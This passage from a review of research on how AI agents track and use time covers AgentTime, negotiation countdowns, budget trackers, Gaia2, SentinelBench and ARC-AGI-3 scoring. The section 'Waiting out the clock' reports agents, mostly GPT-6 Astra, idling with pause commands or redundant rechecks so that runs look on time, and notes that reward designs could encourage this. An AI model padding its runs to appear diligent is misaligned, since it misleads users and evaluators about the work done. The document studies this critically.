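Most of the difference in slope comes from the model. Changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7, while changing the harness moved it by about 0.15. Astra's on-time share fell from 61% to 27%, but its runs in Claude Code were typically only 7% longer, which is enough to miss a 5% margin.

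Part of that fall came from serving the model through a different company. The swapped runs went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. When the team repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through OpenRouter, 7 were on time instead of 12. The swap covered only requests of at most 80 minutes, so the harness could matter more over a whole day.

In its logs, Fable often does most of its reasoning before it first checks the clock, and then counts the requested time from that check, which seems to be why it overruns. On a chemistry question with a 75-second request, it reasoned for ten minutes in Codex, checked the clock to pace itself and answered after 15 minutes.

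### Tasks with no natural end

Fable follows requested durations much better on open-ended tasks, where there is nearly always more to build or improve. Its within-task slope is 0.77 on the 31 open-ended tasks, which come from five benchmarks, and 0.16 on the other 13 benchmarks. When the requested duration is 16 times as long, Fable works about 8.5 times as long on the open-ended tasks and 1.6 times as long on the rest.

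So Fable seems to stop when it considers the task finished, regardless of the requested time, and the request has more influence when the task has no clear end. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, likewise paced itself to the stated maximum on OWE-Bench's open-ended tasks. But a model can scale its working time in proportion to the request without using all the time requested, as the contest problem shows.

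### Waiting out the clock

An agent can also be on time without doing anything useful. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read transcripts of on-time runs, except those on science and general-knowledge questions. They counted a run as working to the end if the result changed in the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was still running. All four of Fable's on-time runs met this standard, but only 11 of Astra's 49 did. Astra rechecked work it had already done in 24 of the others, and in the remaining 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command that paused until the time was nearly up. Sol paused this way in 3 of 13 runs.

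The samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. Rechecking can also be valuable, since an hour of it may uncover a serious mistake. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes Astra as better at following instructions than earlier models and inclined to test small coding tasks more broadly than necessary. Both tendencies fit its results here, since an agent that takes "a full 20 minutes" literally and has finished the task after five will look for something else to do.

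Waiting can be harder to spot when the task is to answer a question. Asked to work on one science question for 75 seconds, Fable had the answer after about 20 seconds, then kept calling the clock until the time had passed. An evaluator who counted those calls as steps would mistake the waiting for work.

The grades are further evidence that much of the extra time achieved little. The longest duration requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same at both for 62 to 64% of tasks, depending on the agent. It rose for only 23 to 25% and fell for roughly one task in eight. Longer work should not often make an answer worse, so chance probably explains many of the falls and some of the rises.

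The result is most informative for Astra, which actually worked about 12 times as long. Fable worked less than twice as long, so its unchanged scores are weak evidence of what 16 times as much work would have achieved. Many tasks also had no room for improvement, because an answer that is already correct after 75 seconds cannot score higher after 20 minutes. Astra averaged 96% on the science questions.

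The requested duration affected scores on some tasks. On one OSWorld task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. However, agents that were on time more often did not necessarily score higher. Sol was on time nearly ten times as often as Fable, but their average scores on comparable runs were almost the same, at 55.6% and 54.6%. Astra averaged 61.9%.

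### Forecasting the time a task will take

To plan its work, an agent needs some idea of how long the next part will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to predict how long every task would take it, then measured the actual time in a separate session with no requested duration or time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median time taken | Typical error factor |
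|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 |

Astra was far better than Fable at keeping to a requested time but slightly worse at forecasting how long a task would take. A model can keep to a requested time mostly by checking a clock, but to make a forecast it has to know how much work the task involves and how fast it works.

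Sol's error is the easiest to correct. Its forecasts rise almost in proportion to the time it takes but are about three times too high on average, so a user could divide them by three. Scaling would not have corrected the forecasts of the older agents in the team's early experiments. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from scratch, both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually guessed about 90 minutes, whatever the task. Opus looked accurate only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5. Newer models may have become better at forecasting, but the comparison is uneven because AgentTime's tasks vary much more in length than ProgramBench's, which makes long and short ones easier to tell apart.

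Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found a similar bias on 68 shorter tasks, most of which the models completed in seconds. GPT-5's forecasts were typically six times too high. Garikaparthi also asked GPT-5 to pick the slower of two tasks. In the 11 pairs where the task that looked harder was the quicker one, GPT-5 picked correctly only twice. Garikaparthi argues that models learn from their training data how long tasks take people, but have no information about their own speed.

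The wording experiments behind AgentTime suggest that models make some allowance for being faster than people. An earlier Fable model forecast that work would take a skilled professional about four times as long as it would take the model, and Sol forecast about three times as long. This allowance can be too small, which would make the models' forecasts for themselves too high. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

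### Estimating the time afterward

An agent can estimate a run's duration much more accurately after the run, because its transcript contains many clues, such as the running times that test programs print and the times when files were last changed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long finished runs had lasted on 23 tasks, and removed these clues in stages. The answers were almost exact when agents had a tool that reported elapsed time, and still fairly accurate when they had only their own session or a transcript of it.

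When the team removed timestamps and other signs of time, Sol's typical error factor rose from 1.07 to 5.38. Astra's rose 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6. This last stage also removed the models' hidden reasoning, so the missing timestamps may not explain the whole change. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from the science questions, where a short transcript contains little else to judge by. Excluding those questions, the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

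The agents apparently infer elapsed time from evidence and have little sense of it otherwise. In an early set of 200 runs per harness, the number of events in the transcript correlated slightly better with the true time than the agents' own reports did (0.91 versus 0.86 in Claude Code, and 0.52 versus 0.48 in Codex). Timestamps left in the conversation give an agent most of what it needs to keep track of time, and some harnesses also display the time remaining.

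### Rewarding an agent for using its time

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra follows requested durations so closely. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that this could come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, if the training emphasizes instructions about duration. Their experiments did not test this.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a model in a related way. A late answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer within the time limit earns a small fixed reward. A correct answer within the limit earns more, plus a bonus proportional to

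sin((π/2) · *t*/*T*)

where *t* is the time used and *T* is the limit. An answer at half the limit earns 71% of the maximum bonus, and one at 90% earns almost 99%. The curve flattens near the deadline, so the model gains little by cutting it close.

With limits set at three-quarters of the usual answering time, the trained model finished 53% of a set of competition mathematics problems on time and had an accuracy of 33%, compared with 30% and 27% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size. But the later of two equally correct answers gets a larger bonus, even if the model spent the extra time waiting. This kind of training could therefore encourage the idling seen in some of Astra's runs.

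### What to ask for

When a question has a definite answer, the user is usually better off if the agent answers and stops. Some of Fable's early finishes are therefore better than Astra's punctual ones, since waiting 20 minutes for a 30-second answer has no benefit and may give a false impression of care. On open-ended work, the user has a good reason to ask for the full time, and an agent that stops after a third of it gives up time that could have improved the work. A single on-time percentage for both kinds of task counts compliance the same whether or not it helps the user.

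A user who does not know which kind of task they have could ask the agent to work for up to two hours, stop when several attempts bring no improvement, and report how it spent the time. AgentTime did not test such a request. Its most important limitation is probably that it used only one wording, since Fable may read "a full 20 minutes" as permission to take that long while Astra reads it as an order. It also tested only three agents from two companies, so it cannot show how common either reading is.

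Requesting a set duration may also be the wrong way to get a quick answer. Anthropic's *prompting claude fable 5*, a guide to Fable 5.1's predecessor, describes the effort setting as the primary control over the trade-off between intelligence, speed and cost, and advises lowering it when a task takes longer than necessary. AgentTime kept every agent at maximum effort, which may partly explain why Fable reasoned for so long before first checking the clock. At a lower setting, it might finish much closer to a requested 75 seconds without being any better at judging time.

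## Negotiation and search tests: showing the agent what is left

In *AgentTime*, agents had to decide when to check the clock. A harness can instead show them the time left at every turn. In one set of negotiations, this raised the share ending in a deal from 4% to 32%.

### Four ways to state a limit

The negotiation result comes from *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), which compared stating the total time once with giving a countdown. Ma and colleagues gave models a clock that they had to consult. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed web-search agents how many searches and page visits they had left. The table gives the wording of each, with example numbers.

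| Form | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Total stated once | "You have exactly 240 seconds from your first message to reach a deal." |
| Time left, shown every turn | "(137 seconds left)" |
| Clock the agent must consult | "get_duration() - Gets the total elapsed time (in seconds)." |
| Count of tool calls | "Query Budget Used: 12, Query Budget Remaining: 88" |

An agent that knows only its total time limit has to estimate how much time has passed. If it also has a clock, it has to remember to check it and work out how much time is left. A countdown shows the time left, so the agent only has to decide what to do next. A limit on turns is also easy to follow, because the agent can count the turns in the conversation.

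### Negotiating against the clock

In the negotiations, two copies of the same model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. They have to agree on seven issues, including salary, start date and vacation, and each has a private table of points. The start date is worth up to 4,000 points to the manager and 1,200 to the candidate, while vacation is worth up to 1,200 to the manager and 4,000 to the candidate, so both gain by trading one for the other. Either side can instead walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

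At each turn, an agent writes a message and can propose a contract, accept the other side's latest proposal or walk away. The pair has 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the harness deducts time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, so a typical 93-word message uses about 37 seconds. The instructions explain this rate, but the agents have no clock.

Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each combination of deadline and condition. The table shows how often GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal.

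| Deadline | Total stated once | Time left shown every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

When the limit was 5 to 9 turns instead of a number of seconds, the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations, so it could negotiate an agreement. It also had enough turns in the timed version. Agents told only the total time exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and five turns had been enough for a deal 99% of the time.

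The countdown mainly made agents more willing to accept offers. With it, the odds that an agent accepted an offer of a given value were 6.4 times higher, while the value of the offers and the number of words agents wrote stayed about the same. The last offer was typically worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 if both walked away, so holding out until time expired was a serious mistake.

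In another condition, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with the message "(Deadline approaching--act with urgency.)" at every turn. This led to more deals than the countdown did, although it contained no information about the time left. The problem therefore seems to be not only difficulty tracking time but partly that the model does not act on a deadline unless something reminds it to. The comparison with turn limits is also imperfect, because a long message counts the same as a short one under a turn limit.

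In May 2026 the team tested two more conditions. In one, the harness repeated the original total at every turn. In the other, the team instructed agents to count the words so far, convert them to seconds and subtract the result from the total. The table shows the change in the deal rate, in percentage points, compared with stating the total once. The countdown has two figures because the team tested it again alongside each new condition.

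| Model | Total repeated every turn | Told to estimate the time left | Time left shown every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +12.4 | +28.0 and +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +34.0 | +20.7 and +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | −2.0 | +9.0 and +19.0 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time itself than when the harness supplied it. It could evidently track time well enough to benefit, but did not do so without instructions. GPT-5-mini gained nothing from them. When the team stopped counting speech against the time limit, GPT-5-mini's deal rate was 95 to 98% when it was told only the total time, but 21 to 60% when it had to estimate the time. The extra reasoning may have used up time, though that would not explain why the other two models improved.

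The effect of a countdown also depends on the model and on how tight the deadline is. The gain was statistically significant in five of ten model configurations. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off reached a deal about 31% of the time with or without a countdown. With reasoning switched on, it wrote around 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and sent only about two messages per negotiation, so there was little a countdown could improve. Without the charge for speech, a countdown raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds, but at two minutes every negotiation ended in a deal with or without one. These models are all from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's results on AgentTime suggest that some newer models keep time much better when they have a clock.

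### The budget tracker

Liu and colleagues limited tool calls instead of time. Their web-search agent had separate budgets for search queries and page visits, and a "budget tracker" kept it informed:

1. The instructions explain the two budgets and recommend how to spend them. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open up to two or three pages. With 10 to 30% left, it should send one focused query and open at most one page.
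2. The agent reasons about its next move and calls a tool. Each query or web address uses one unit.
3. The harness returns the results, followed by the number of units used and remaining for each tool.
4. The agent takes the new count into account and searches again, opens a page or answers. The run ends when it answers or exhausts either budget.

The next table compares accuracy with and without the tracker when every agent had 100 units per tool. BrowseComp questions require persistent web browsing, BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart, and HLE-Search contains questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require a search.

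| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

All nine scores rose, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, although some gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The limit of 100 did not constrain the ordinary agents. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches whether its limit was 30 or 100, because it usually stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck.

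With only 10 units per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about what the model scored with 100 units and no tracker. The model improved partly because it used more of the small budget, spending 6.8 cents per question instead of 5.2. It also opened more pages per search, so it saw more than the short excerpts in the search results.

The effect was much larger on coding. With a limit of 50 tool calls on SWE-bench Verified, the tracker raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the number of calls and the cost hardly changed. Without the tracker, the agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average, so many runs probably reached the limit before the agent had submitted a fix. With a limit of 70 calls, the gain was smaller, from 63.0% to 70.0%. Showing an agent how much it has left seems to help most when the limit is tight enough to interrupt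 useful work.

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which adds a planning step and checks each proposed answer. It scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with the same limit of 100 units per tool, nearly twice the ordinary agent's score. But it kept starting new attempts until a budget ran out, so it used about 87 searches and $1.10 per question, compared with 14 searches and $0.10 for the ordinary agent.

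### Estimating how much is still needed

Knowing that 30% of a budget remains is more useful to an agent that can judge how much work is left. *BAGEN* tests this judgment separately from the task. The researchers let an agent work with no budget and recorded the run. They then replayed the recording up to each turn, told the same model how much it had used and what the limit was, and asked whether it could still finish. The model had to give a range for the amount it still needed or answer "impossible". Because the run was already over, the researchers knew the correct answer.

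A range that misses the true amount *R* scores zero. A range from *L* to *H* that contains *R* scores

max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*)

so narrow ranges score higher. If the agent needed another 1,000 tokens, an estimate of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, and an estimate of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful.

The study covered five models and four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, coding problems from SWE-bench, and running a warehouse with limited money, time and space. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, on the warehouse task, where half of its ranges contained the true amount. On coding, that share varied by model from 6.5% to 44.3%. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every task. AgentTime's agents instead overestimated their running time, but they were predicting minutes for a whole task, not the tokens needed to finish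 one already under way.

The models' warnings were more useful than their ranges. Stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

These totals depend heavily on the warehouse task, where the researchers deliberately put half the targets out of reach. On coding, the savings ranged from 7 to 51% with no false alarms, while on search questions four of the five models saved almost nothing. The savings are also hypothetical, since no agent saw a budget while it worked. BAGEN shows that a model can often warn of an overrun when asked, but not that it would do so unprompted.

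Training improved the warnings much more than the ranges. Training a small Qwen model on correct examples from the puzzle raised its accuracy at telling whether a run could still succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, its ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

### Reading a clock and acting on it

Ma and colleagues tested whether models use a clock when they have one. The clock was the only tool available. They timed each model on each problem without a limit, then set its limit at a multiple of that time. The table shows the results with the limit at three-quarters of the untimed duration on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

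| Model | GPQA, checked the clock | GPQA, on time | MATH, checked the clock | MATH, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8% | 48% | 8% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 36% | 66% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 100% | 52% | 100% | 56% |

Checking the clock did not guarantee that a model finished on time. Qwen3-8B checked it on nearly every science question and was late on almost two-thirds of them, while GPT-5.1 rarely checked and was late less often.

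Ma and colleagues first trained the model on about a million solutions in which a larger model checked a timer as it worked. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward for using the available time. They multiplied the clock's readings by varying factors, so that the model had to respond to the clock and could not rely on its usual speed. Most of the improvement came from the worked solutions, which raised the on-time rate on GPQA from 36% to 48%. Reinforcement learning added another 4 points on GPQA and nothing on MATH.

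Ma and colleagues also used text adventure games to show that a wall-clock limit favors different models depending on how long tools take to respond. When the game responded instantly, an 8-billion-parameter model beat models of 14 and 32 billion on one game at limits of 50 to 120 seconds, because its speed let it take more actions. When every action took about 50 seconds, all the models had time for a similar number of actions, and the largest model scored highest on all four games.

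A time reading can also fail to change decisions that don't involve a deadline. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents notice that their information is out of date in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. If a user asks again about a share price that the agent looked up an hour ago, the agent should look it up again, but it doesn't need to do so for the radius of the Earth. Cheng and colleagues wrote 1,864 such conversations, varied the delay before the user's last message, and asked people whether the agent should call a tool or answer from what it already knew.

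They kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed and scored each model by averaging how often it called a tool when people thought it should and how often it refrained when people thought it should not. Without timestamps, the models scored about 50%, the same as random guessing. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The models could work out the delay from the timestamps, but mostly failed to use it when deciding whether to call a tool. Changing the prompt helped most models only a little, while training on examples of people's preferences was more promising.

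### Help with the task, or with the skill being tested

The negotiation results are a good reason to show the time left when a benchmark is meant to measure something other than the ability to track time. A deal rate of 4% is a poor measure of bargaining skill for a model that reaches a deal almost every time under a turn limit. Users can also easily provide a countdown in practice, so a score without one may reflect a handicap they can remove.

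The opposing view is that some users want to give an agent a deadline and leave it alone, so keeping track of time is part of the job. BAGEN found that success at a task was only weakly correlated (about 0.35) with accurate estimates of what it would take, which supports treating this as a separate ability. A countdown can also change how models compare. When the total was stated once, Qwen3-8B without reasoning had a deal rate of 31%, compared with 4% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. With a countdown, both reached 32%.

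An agent that sees "137 seconds left" still has to decide whether to accept the current offer, whereas an instruction to act with urgency partly makes that decision for it. The budget tracker supplies both a count and spending rules, so we can't tell from its results how much the count helps on its own. Showing the remaining time or calls without advice seems the better default for tests of negotiation, search or coding. A test of time management should leave out the countdown but provide a clock, since few real agents have to estimate time by counting words.

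### Whether reminders make agents finish too soon

A reminder that time is short could lead an agent to settle for poor work when it still has time to do better. None of these experiments tests this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The budget tracker did not generally make agents stop earlier. On SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 70 calls, agents used slightly more calls with the tracker than without it, averaging 55.1 instead of 53.6. On customer-service tasks with a limit of 10 calls, they used fewer, 5.4 instead of 6.3, but their success rate rose from 47.8% to 55.5%. Under the tracker's rules, an agent that is still uncertain and cannot search further is supposed to give no answer, even though its guess might have been correct.

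In Ma and colleagues' tests, too, short limits produced few hasty mistakes. At three-quarters of the usual time, 34% of GPT-5.1's MATH answers were on time, and all of those were correct. On GPQA, 48% were on time, and 44% were both on time and correct. Most of the points lost at this limit therefore came from late answers, although Ma and colleagues suggest that time pressure lowered the scores by making the model's reasoning too brief.

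Showing the agent what is left may sometimes do harm. When two copies of Qwen3-8B negotiated with reasoning turned off, a countdown lowered the average value of the last offer from about 9,100 points to 6,500 and did not produce more deals. On OWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped sooner and scored lower when its instructions stated a shorter limit, so repeated reminders of a tight limit might have a similar effect.

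The urgency message seems most likely to make agents finish too early, because it appears from the first reply onward, even with five minutes left. In a negotiation that fails without a deal, the pressure to accept is mostly useful. On an open-ended task such as designing an aircraft, the same message could lead an agent to submit its first workable design. An evaluator could test this by adding the message to some runs with a generous limit and comparing their scores and unused time with those of runs without it.

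## Gaia2, SentinelBench and ARC-AGI-3: when speed or economy is part of the task

Most limits on agents exist to control costs. A bug fix that takes three hours is usually worth as much as the same fix after two, so a benchmark that fails the slower agent may penalize a delay the user doesn't mind. Speed itself matters when the situation changes while the agent is thinking. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls an environment synchronous if it stays the same until the agent acts, and real-time if it keeps changing. Coding is mostly synchronous, while driving is real-time.

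A designer may also count actions to measure how well an agent learns from little experience. On such a benchmark, an agent that needs fewer actions does better, however long it thinks about each one.

### Gaia2's clock

Meta's Gaia2 (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. In its 1,120 scenarios, the phone's clock keeps running while the model generates its response. If a model takes a minute to decide what to do, a minute passes on the phone, and new messages may arrive before it acts.

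Many simulations instead pause while the agent thinks. *ARE* (2025), an earlier report on Gaia2, contrasts Gaia2 with Vending-Bench, where time advances only when the agent acts and customers' purchases arrive in one batch each simulated morning. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot benchmark where looking at the scene takes no simulated time, so a moving ball that the agent has to catch stays fixed in the air however long the agent studies it.

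One group of Gaia2 scenarios tests timing directly. In one, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting that day to ask who is ordering the cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The grader checks every action that changes something on the phone against a reference solution, and a time-sensitive action counts only if it falls within a set window. The agent can read messages and look things up without penalty, except for the time this takes.

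Suppose a fast model takes 5 seconds per action and a slow one takes 90. Both send the messages and then call a tool that waits for three minutes. (The simulation skips ahead during such waits to save the evaluator time.) Each model then checks for replies and orders the cab. The fast model's order arrives 10 seconds after the wait ends, and the slow model's arrives three minutes after. If the window is one minute, only the fast model passes, although both took the same actions.

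Outages and overloaded servers could distort these results, as they do on Terminal-Bench, so Froger and colleagues pause the simulation while the model responds, then move the clock forward by a simulated generation time. This keeps technical faults from using up the agent's time, while the model's ordinary speed still affects its results.

### What happens when thinking takes no time

Froger and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the share of scenarios it solved in three groups.

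| Reasoning effort | Making a series of changes | Finding information | Acting on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 26.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at the first two kinds of task and worse at the third. To find out why, the team reran the timing scenarios with generation time set to zero. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude Sonnet 4, which had been among the best models on these scenarios and rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

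GPT-5's zero was therefore only partly due to slowness. It could choose the right actions in about a third of the tasks but took too long to do so, and it failed the other two-thirds even when thinking took no time. Some scenarios require several actions at almost the same moment, which the harness made difficult by allowing only one tool call per step.

The score with the clock running is the right one for a user who wants the cab. The other score helps predict how the same model would do if a provider served it faster. All of these models are from 2025, so neither set of scores shows how current agents perform, but the comparison would work just as well on newer ones.

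### Thinking longer or acting in time

An agent could do better on such tasks if it thought hard only when it had time to. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off between thinking longer and acting in time with three simple video games. In Freeway, the player crosses a road full of moving cars. In Snake, food appears and soon disappears. In Overcooked, the player cooks with a partner who keeps working.

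The games advance by one step each time the agent has generated a set number of tokens, from 32,000 under the lowest time pressure to 4,000 under the highest. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction. Wen and colleagues compared three designs:

- A reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, and chooses an action at every step.
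- A planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which may think through several steps of the game before it produces a plan.
- AgileThinker runs both models at once. The reasoning model plans without interruption, and near the end of each step the fast model reads the unfinished plan and the current state of the game, then chooses an action.

Scores run from 0 to 1. As time pressure rose from lowest to highest, the planning agent's average fell from 0.92 to 0.05 because the game had changed by the time it finished planning. In one run, it steered the snake into a wall because its plan was based on the snake's earlier position. The reactive agent coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. AgileThinker's score fell only to 0.58 under the highest time pressure and to 0.50 in the hardest games.

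Cutting a model's reasoning short worked much worse than using a fast model. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 at a token limit and made it answer, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. For the most part, R1 chose useful actions only when its reasoning finished within the limit.

A clock that counts tokens gives the same result on any server, which makes experiments repeatable. However, it doesn't account for some models generating tokens faster than others, and models also divide text into tokens differently. Wen and colleagues therefore advise using their games to compare designs built on the same models, rather than to rank models from different companies.

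They also checked the results in real time. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so they let the games advance every six minutes, enough time to generate roughly 8,000 tokens.

| Design | Score in Overcooked | Score in Freeway | Score in Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models at once (AgileThinker) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Reactive agent | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Planning agent | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

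AgileThinker won all three games, which supports combining a fast model with a slow one. But the cars in one game move only once every six minutes, so the experiment doesn't show that either model could keep up with real traffic.

### SentinelBench: waiting for something to happen

On some tasks, an agent cannot make the result come sooner. Reloading a page will not make concert tickets go on sale, so the agent should watch, wait and act when they do. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, presents 100 such tasks from Microsoft. The tasks run on ten imitation websites, where events follow a script whatever the agent does. In one task, the agent watches a music feed and has to like a song whose lyrics mention "subway" when it appears.

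Each task lasts up to ten minutes by default. The agent ends it by opening a contact page, and the harness then queries the website's database to check whether the agent passed. The agent's own claim of success doesn't affect the result. In 38 of the tasks, the agent only has to notice an event and notify the user. In another 42, it also has to act, such as by opening chat channels to look for new messages.

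In the remaining 20 tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Without these tasks, an agent that knew about the ten-minute limit could report success in the last few seconds and pass many of the tasks that require only a notification. These tasks require the agent to wait until time runs out, whereas AgentTime's agents sometimes did so needlessly after they had finished.

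SentinelBench is more a test of whether an agent notices an event than of how quickly it reacts. The conditions that agents watch for persist once they occur, so an agent that notices one a few minutes late can still pass. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet included tasks where the opportunity disappears, such as buying a stock during a brief dip.

### The cost of checking

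Maldaner and colleagues gave agents one of two waiting tools. The first puts the agent to sleep for a number of seconds before it checks the page again. The second takes a condition to watch for. A simple program compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second. It calls the model only when new text appears, to check whether that text meets the condition.

They ran GPT-5.4 with both tools, first at the default length and then with the events spread over 40 minutes.

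| Maximum task length | Median cost with sleep | Median cost with a condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $1.17 | $0.23 | 5.1 |
| 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 | 9.7 |

Making the task four times as long quadrupled the cost with the sleep tool but only doubled it with the condition tool. At the sleep tool's rate, watching a page for eight hours would cost about $56. The most expensive successful run with the sleep tool cost $31.15, and the agent spent nearly all of that run waiting.

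The extra checks did not improve the results. In the 40-minute version, GPT-5.4 passed 69 tasks with the condition tool and 56 with the sleep tool. In the ten-minute version with the sleep tool, it passed only 70% of the tasks in which no event occurred, while every other combination of model and tool passed at least 95% of them. The logs show that it often stopped too early and reported, correctly, that the event had not happened.

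A step limit would penalize frequent checking, but it might also cut off an agent that was right to keep waiting. Maldaner and colleagues leave cost out of the SentinelBench score and report it separately, so users can decide how much a missed event matters compared with the cost of watching for it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores economy

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of colored cells and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The games are turn-based, so nothing changes while the player thinks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, chose this format to test reasoning instead of reflexes.

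An action is a move or click that affects the game. Reasoning and internal tool calls do not count, so an agent can think for an hour before each move without losing points. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores (1/2)², or 25%. One that matches the baseline scores 100%, and one that needs ten times as many actions scores 1%. ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 115%, so that a single lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result.

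The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, because the first levels are easy tutorials. Uncompleted levels score zero. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15, or 66.7%, for an agent that completes the first four of five levels. The final score is the average over all games.

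The human baseline comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed a level by how few actions they took and uses the median, or the third-placed person if four completed it. At the launch in March 2026, the second-best person set the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, since one early choice in a game could rule out the lowest possible number of actions. Changing the baseline and raising the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115% together added about half a percentage point to scores.

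The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, just as METR's task lengths leave out people who failed. Only 2 of 14 players finished every level of one public game, so the baseline for its last level reflects those two rather than the typical player.

### A cutoff at five times the human count

Testing a strong model on every game can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, limits agents to five times the human number of actions on each level. It describes the effect on scores as negligible, because an agent that needed more actions would earn less than 4% for the level.

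This is true of the level itself, but the agent has to complete the levels in order. Suppose an agent matches people on level 1 of a five-level game, needs six times as many actions as they do on level 2 because it is still learning the rules, and matches them on levels 3 to 5. Without the cutoff, it would score 87% on the game. If the cutoff ends the whole game, as the report's wording suggests, it scores less than 7%. An agent that learns slowly and then plays well could lose most of its score to a limit meant only to save money.

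### The latest scores

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. By November 2026, the strongest models had almost perfect scores. The first row below comes from the technical report, and the others from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
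| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

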